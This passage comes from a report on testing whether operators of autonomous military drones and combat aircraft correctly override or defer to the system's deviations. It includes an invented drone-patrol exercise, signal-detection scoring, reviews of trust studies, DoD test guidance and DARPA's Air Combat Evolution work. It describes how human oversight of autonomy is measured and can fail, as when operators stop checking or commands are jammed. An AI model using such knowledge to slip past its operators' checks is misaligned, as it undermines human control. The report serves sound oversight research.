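Operators will not consult a heatmap during a dogfight, so *Search* expects instructors to turn the ratings into instinct through practice. That makes software updates harder to handle, because operators cannot relearn their instincts every time an engineer changes the code. Instructors could reduce this problem by drilling habits that stay useful after an update, such as checking an independent source and keeping a safe heading ready, and leaving the ratings for the briefing before each mission.

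### An illustrative exercise

This invented exercise has not been tested. An operator on the ground supervises a drone patrolling a rectangular area at 200 metres a second. A crewed tanker is refuelling other aircraft in the next block of airspace to the east. At 14:06 the drone leaves its northbound route, turns east and sends the message "Turning east. Airspace ahead closed." The tanker's block is 24 kilometres away, so the operator has two minutes before the drone reaches it.

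The turn and the message are identical in all three versions. Only the operator's other sources of information differ.

| Version | What the operator can find out | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | The airspace feed, which does not come from the drone, shows that the area to the north closed at 14:05. Ground radar confirms the drone's position, and its new route stays inside the patrol area. | Defer, and watch that the drone turns north again before it reaches the tanker's block. |
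| Unjustified | The feed is up to date and shows no closure. Radar places the drone five kilometres from where it reports itself to be. | Override at once with a westerly heading, not a map position, because the drone has its own position wrong. Check on radar that it turns, and warn the tanker if it does not. |
| Unclear | Radar confirms the drone's position, but the feed last updated 20 minutes ago. | Order the drone to circle where it is and ask the airspace controller. Let it continue if the controller confirms the closure, and send it back to its route if not. |

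In the unclear version, the instructor tosses a coin to decide whether the airspace has really closed. Trainees who order the aircraft to circle are correct either way, which teaches them that a good decision doesn't depend on how the coin landed.

Instructors should run the versions in random order, some on long patrols where nothing else happens. They should also change the direction, message and clues between sessions. Otherwise trainees will learn that an old feed means "circle" instead of learning to look for independent evidence.

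Afterwards, the instructor replays the flight, including what the drone would have done without the operator's command, and asks:

- What did you think the drone was doing when it first turned, and what made you think so?
- Which of your sources did not depend on the drone?
- How long did you think you had, and how long did you really have?
- What would have changed your mind?
- If you sent a command, how did you check that the drone had obeyed it?
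- Would you have done the same if the tanker had not been there?
- If the drone made this turn again tomorrow, after a software update, what would you do differently?

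## How can a force test whether its operators get it right?

After training its operators, a force still has to find out whether they override and defer in the right cases. Override rates and trust ratings are easy to collect, but they don't measure this. Suppose an operator overrides 10 of 100 deviations. If those ten were the only wrong ones, the operator judged perfectly. If 50 were wrong, the operator accepted at least 40 wrong deviations. A high average trust rating is also ambiguous, because the system may not deserve that trust.

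### Four outcomes and two measures

Testers have to record whether each deviation was right as well as what the operator did about it. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | The deviation was wrong | The deviation was right |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator overrode** | Correct override | Unneeded override |
| **Operator deferred** | Missed error | Correct deference |

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, turns these counts into two measures. Let H be the share of wrong deviations that the operator overrode, and F the share of right deviations that the operator overrode. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Then:

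Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well an operator can tell wrong deviations from right ones, and is zero for someone who guesses. Bias measures which way the operator leans, and is negative for a leaning towards overriding and positive for one towards deferring.

Suppose two operators each face 50 wrong deviations and 50 right ones.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
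|---|---|---|
| Wrong deviations overridden | 45 | 30 |
| Right deviations overridden | 20 | 5 |
| Total errors | 25 | 25 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Bias (c) | −0.51 | +0.51 |

The operators make the same number of errors and are equally good at telling the deviations apart. If both kinds of error are equally bad, A overrides too readily and B too rarely. Giving each operator a different rule could correct that, but telling both to be more cautious about overriding would help A and make B worse.

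With a bias of zero, each would make about 22 errors instead of 25. The remaining errors come from limited sensitivity. No rule about when to override can remove them, but better displays or training might reduce them. If they raised d′ to 2.5, A would make about 13 errors, even if A remained just as willing to override.

Zero is not always the best bias. It depends on the same losses as the override threshold, and on p, the share of deviations that are right:

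best c = ln[pR / ((1 − p)W)] ÷ d′

If wrongly deferring is ten times as bad as wrongly overriding, the best bias for both operators is about −1.5. Operator A already wrongly overrides four times for every time they wrongly defer, but should override more often.

These measures need a lot of data. Even after 100 deviations, A's true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.1. The measures also assume that the operator either overrides or defers, so testers should separately record any order to hold, then score the decision that follows. An override that comes too late to prevent the harm should count as a missed error.

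Testers can score published results in the same way. For example, the override rates in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* give a d′ of only about 0.3.

### What the instruments record

| Instrument | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | What operators report about their attitude | People may not act on the attitude they report. |
| Behaviour log | Overrides, acceptances and time under automatic control | It mixes good and bad decisions unless testers score each one. |
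| Eye tracking | Where operators look and for how long | People can look at a display without noticing an error. |
| Response time | The delay between an event and a command | A fast response may be skilled or merely reflexive. |

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is a nine-item questionnaire about how well people think they understand a system and how well they think it performs. Vogl and colleagues gave it to the aviators in their experiment on displays and handoffs, and neither score changed clearly with the display or the handoff method. The software was equally reliable throughout, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the questionnaire is flawed.

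A harder test of a trust questionnaire is whether its scores change when reliability does. Wilson, Long and colleagues, in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 Army drone operators an hour-long simulated search with software that pointed out possible targets. The software was 90% accurate for half of them and 70% accurate for the rest. Scores on two standard trust questionnaires did not differ significantly between the groups. Operators with the better software agreed more strongly that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain, but with so many questions, the answers to one may differ by chance. The pandemic also kept the study below its planned 34 participants. Either the questionnaires were insensitive or trust hardly differed between the groups.

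Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) also found in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* that stated trust predicted behaviour poorly. Seventeen Army aviators managed four desktop tasks at once and could hand any of them to software that was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. Neither their general attitude to automation nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used it. They also used it about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%.

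The study had only 17 participants, so it could have missed a weak or moderate relationship. Using the less reliable software may also have been sensible, since aviators who used automation more scored better. The aviators accepted the software's prompts more often when their workload was higher, so a high acceptance rate may mean that operators are busy rather than that they trust the software.

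Ranes and colleagues also recommend behavioural measures for aviation. They define "intervention" to include overriding accurate automation, and "reliance" to include leaving automation's mistakes uncorrected. These two measures are useful for testing judgement only after someone has sorted the decisions into the four outcomes.

Asking about trust during the mission may work better than asking afterwards. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people supervised simulated drones looking for tornado survivors. Software suggested flight paths, alternating between good and poor ones every three minutes. People could inspect a suggestion first, or accept or reject it without inspecting it. Every 30 seconds, a prompt appeared for them to rate their trust from 1 to 5.

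People who reported more trust were more likely to accept suggestions without reading them. But the statistical test treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent, which makes the link look more certain than it is. Trust ratings had no meaningful correlation with mission performance, and participants often ignored the prompt until a researcher reminded them.

The record of who inspected the suggestions is probably more useful than the ratings. Participants inspected 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions, rejected 96 sets unread and accepted 23 unread. An operator who accepts a good route unread has merely been lucky, but would get the same score in the table of four outcomes as one who showed some judgement by inspecting it first.

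Eye tracking can provide similar evidence when there is no button to press. It can also split a slow response into the time the operator took to look at the right display and the time they then took to decide. A display designer would try to shorten the first delay, and an instructor the second. But operators can look at a display and still miss a failure, as they did in the Georgia Tech surveillance experiment.

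### What US test guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main rules for testing these systems under realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate the AI model together with its users and the rest of the system. They must also examine how easy the system is to use, how quickly it responds, and how often it performs unintended tasks. The manual also calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators." Testers would learn most by linking these measurements, so that each unintended action has a record of what the operator saw and did.

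The manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because test procedures for them are not mature. That is a serious gap for autonomous combat aircraft, since developers have used reinforcement learning to train dogfighting software.

Guidance for earlier testing, during development, also covers operators. A slide set from the Department of Defense (2023) quotes an instruction that calls for tests in which "actual operators" carry out complete scenarios in a controlled environment. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes testing calibrated trust and human-machine teaming as critical to avoiding costly rework.

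A force may know what to test but lack good measures for it, a problem on which official testers and their critics largely agree. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature". *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025), published the same month, criticises testing for concentrating on the machine's performance and reliability while neglecting how it fits with its operators.

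### What Air Combat Evolution measured

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took up this question in real flight through its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which developed AI that could fly a fighter in a dogfight while the pilot attended to other things. According to its original announcement, quoted in Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen*, the programme would "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" pilots' trust. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because calibration sometimes means lowering a pilot's trust.

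*Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a presentation by an Air Force test commander, describes one way to measure a pilot's trust in autonomy. The pilot supervises a semi-automated dogfight while also doing a mission commander's work, and a helmet-mounted eye tracker shows how the pilot divides attention between the two. A pilot who trusts the autonomy should spend more time on the mission commander's work.

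In a similar experiment, Highland, Schnell and colleagues studied nine pilots in live dogfights (*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, 2022). They measured when the pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked it and how hard they were working. Smith and Schnell, partly funded by ACE, later also recorded head position.

Highland and colleagues validated their measures against conventional trust ratings, although the Army studies give reason to doubt that such ratings predict behaviour. Highland and colleagues also left for later work the question of whether trust was appropriate, excessive or insufficient. Answering it requires a separate measure of how good the autonomy is. Slides published in 2022 by NDIA, a US defence industry association, propose having a third party rate the autonomy on its past performance in similar situations.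 Testers could then compare the pilot's trust with that rating. The software company SoarTech tested a display that showed pilots how trustworthy the AI was, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021).

Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for ACE's best-known flights, in which an AI flew an X-62A, a modified F-16, against a crewed fighter. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials withheld the AI's win-loss record for national security reasons, though they said it had performed well in general.

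Javorsek also suggested judging combat autonomy by flight hours per disengagement, much as driverless-car companies use miles per disengagement. This measure has the same weakness as an override rate. A long run without a disengagement may mean the autonomy flew well or the pilot stopped checking it.

### Who decides that a deviation was right?

In a simulator, test designers can settle beforehand whether the system is right to deviate by building in a fault or a real reason to deviate. After a live flight, someone has to judge whether it was right. A panel could do this from a replay of the deviation, without knowing what the operator did or how the flight ended, since a crash would make almost any decision to defer to the system look foolish. The panel should then judge separately whether the operator's choice was reasonable given the information available at the time.

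Mistakes by the panel make operators look worse than they are. If the panel misclassifies one deviation in ten, Operator A's measured d′ falls from 1.53 to about 1.16. At least two people should therefore classify each deviation independently, and the results should include how often they disagreed.

Software may help the panel handle the volume of data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is working with the Air Force's CCA experimental unit to add an AI assistant called ARCADE to the unit's mission debriefings. But any tool that relies on an aircraft's own sensor logs could repeat the error that caused the deviation, so the panel would still need radar tracks or some other independent record.

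### How many deviations does a test need?

Suppose an operator misses a proportion q of wrong deviations. The chance of stopping n in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below q, testers need a run of successes long enough to make that chance 5% or less, which works out at roughly:

n ≈ 3 / q

| Claim about missed errors | Wrong deviations needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
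| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |

A single miss raises the middle figure from 59 to 93. The test also needs a similar number of cases where the system was right to deviate, because otherwise an operator could pass by overriding every deviation.

In the earlier example, wrong deviations occurred in one mission in 100, so it would take about 5,900 missions to observe 59 of them. A simulator that presented five per session could reach that number in 12 sessions. Testers could also show one wrong deviation to each of 59 operators, but that would measure the average for the force and could hide a few operators who miss most errors.

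The same arithmetic explains why live testing is slow. Javorsek cites an estimate that a driverless car would need 275 million miles to prove itself as trustworthy as a human driver. That figure is 3 divided by a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At the time, the Air Force had one or two aircraft for testing combat autonomy, so he wanted to convert whole squadrons of crewed aircraft into test aircraft.

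### Keeping the surprises surprising

Operators who know they are being tested watch for trouble, so a simulator score probably overstates how well they would do on a quiet patrol. Only the first deviation in a session is likely to surprise them, so testers should report those results separately. Testers should also insert some deviations into routine training flights, after operators have agreed to be tested without notice at some point during the year. Live tests would also need a safety pilot or a block of empty airspace.

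Operators in a test should be as tired as they would be on a mission. Wilson and colleagues tested most of their participants after a duty day of more than 12 hours, and none on a day off. The most tired operators showed the largest difference in trust between the accurate and inaccurate software. With 22 people split into six groups, the study is weak evidence about the direction of fatigue's effect, but it is a reason not to test only rested volunteers.

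A force can also monitor operators in service for unusual patterns in how they accept recommendations, as Larwood and colleagues suggest. An operator who has accepted every recommendation for six months may have worked with unusually good software or may have stopped checking it. The force cannot tell which from the pattern alone, but can use it to help decide whom to test in a simulator.

### Retesting after an update

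Combat software can change faster than testers can collect results. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. *DoD Manual 5000.101* requires operational testing to keep pace with changes to the AI model and to continue once the system is in service. But according to slides on AI testing from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components.

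Testers could run the old and new software through the same recorded scenarios and compare where each deviates. They would then retest operators on the deviations that changed, plus a sample of the rest in case the comparison missed something.

An update that only improves the software can still make an operator's old habits wrong. In the earlier example, a lower fault rate raised the share of deviations that were correct from 47% to 78%. If both errors are equally bad, this moves the best bias for an operator with a d′ of 1.53 from about −0.1 to 0.8. An operator who was well calibrated before the update would now override too often, so the force should tell operators about the new rate before it tests them again.

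### Does the override itself work?

If operators override 90% of wrong deviations but only 90% of their commands take effect in time, they stop 81% of those deviations. Testers should report both the override rate and the share of commands that take effect in time, because more training would improve the first and better engineering would improve the second.

The test should run from the operator's control to the aircraft's movement, with the link slow, noisy or jammed. Average signal loss can be misleading. If the control station sends a command three times, one second apart, and each copy has an independent 70% chance of getting through, at least one copy arrives 97% of the time. But a jammer that blocks the link for ten seconds will stop all three. Testers need to try long interruptions as well as scattered losses, and to check that the lost-link procedure starts when it should. To show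 that the override fails less than 1% of the time in any one of these conditions, they need about 300 successes in a row.

A force should also check what the operator's display shows. If it shows only that a command was sent, the operator could stop watching an aircraft that never received it. The display should confirm separately that the aircraft has received the command and that it has begun to turn.

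A force should test late commands separately. A heading that was safe when the operator sent it may point the aircraft at other traffic 20 seconds later. The aircraft should discard an expired heading command and report doing so while the operator still has time to send another.
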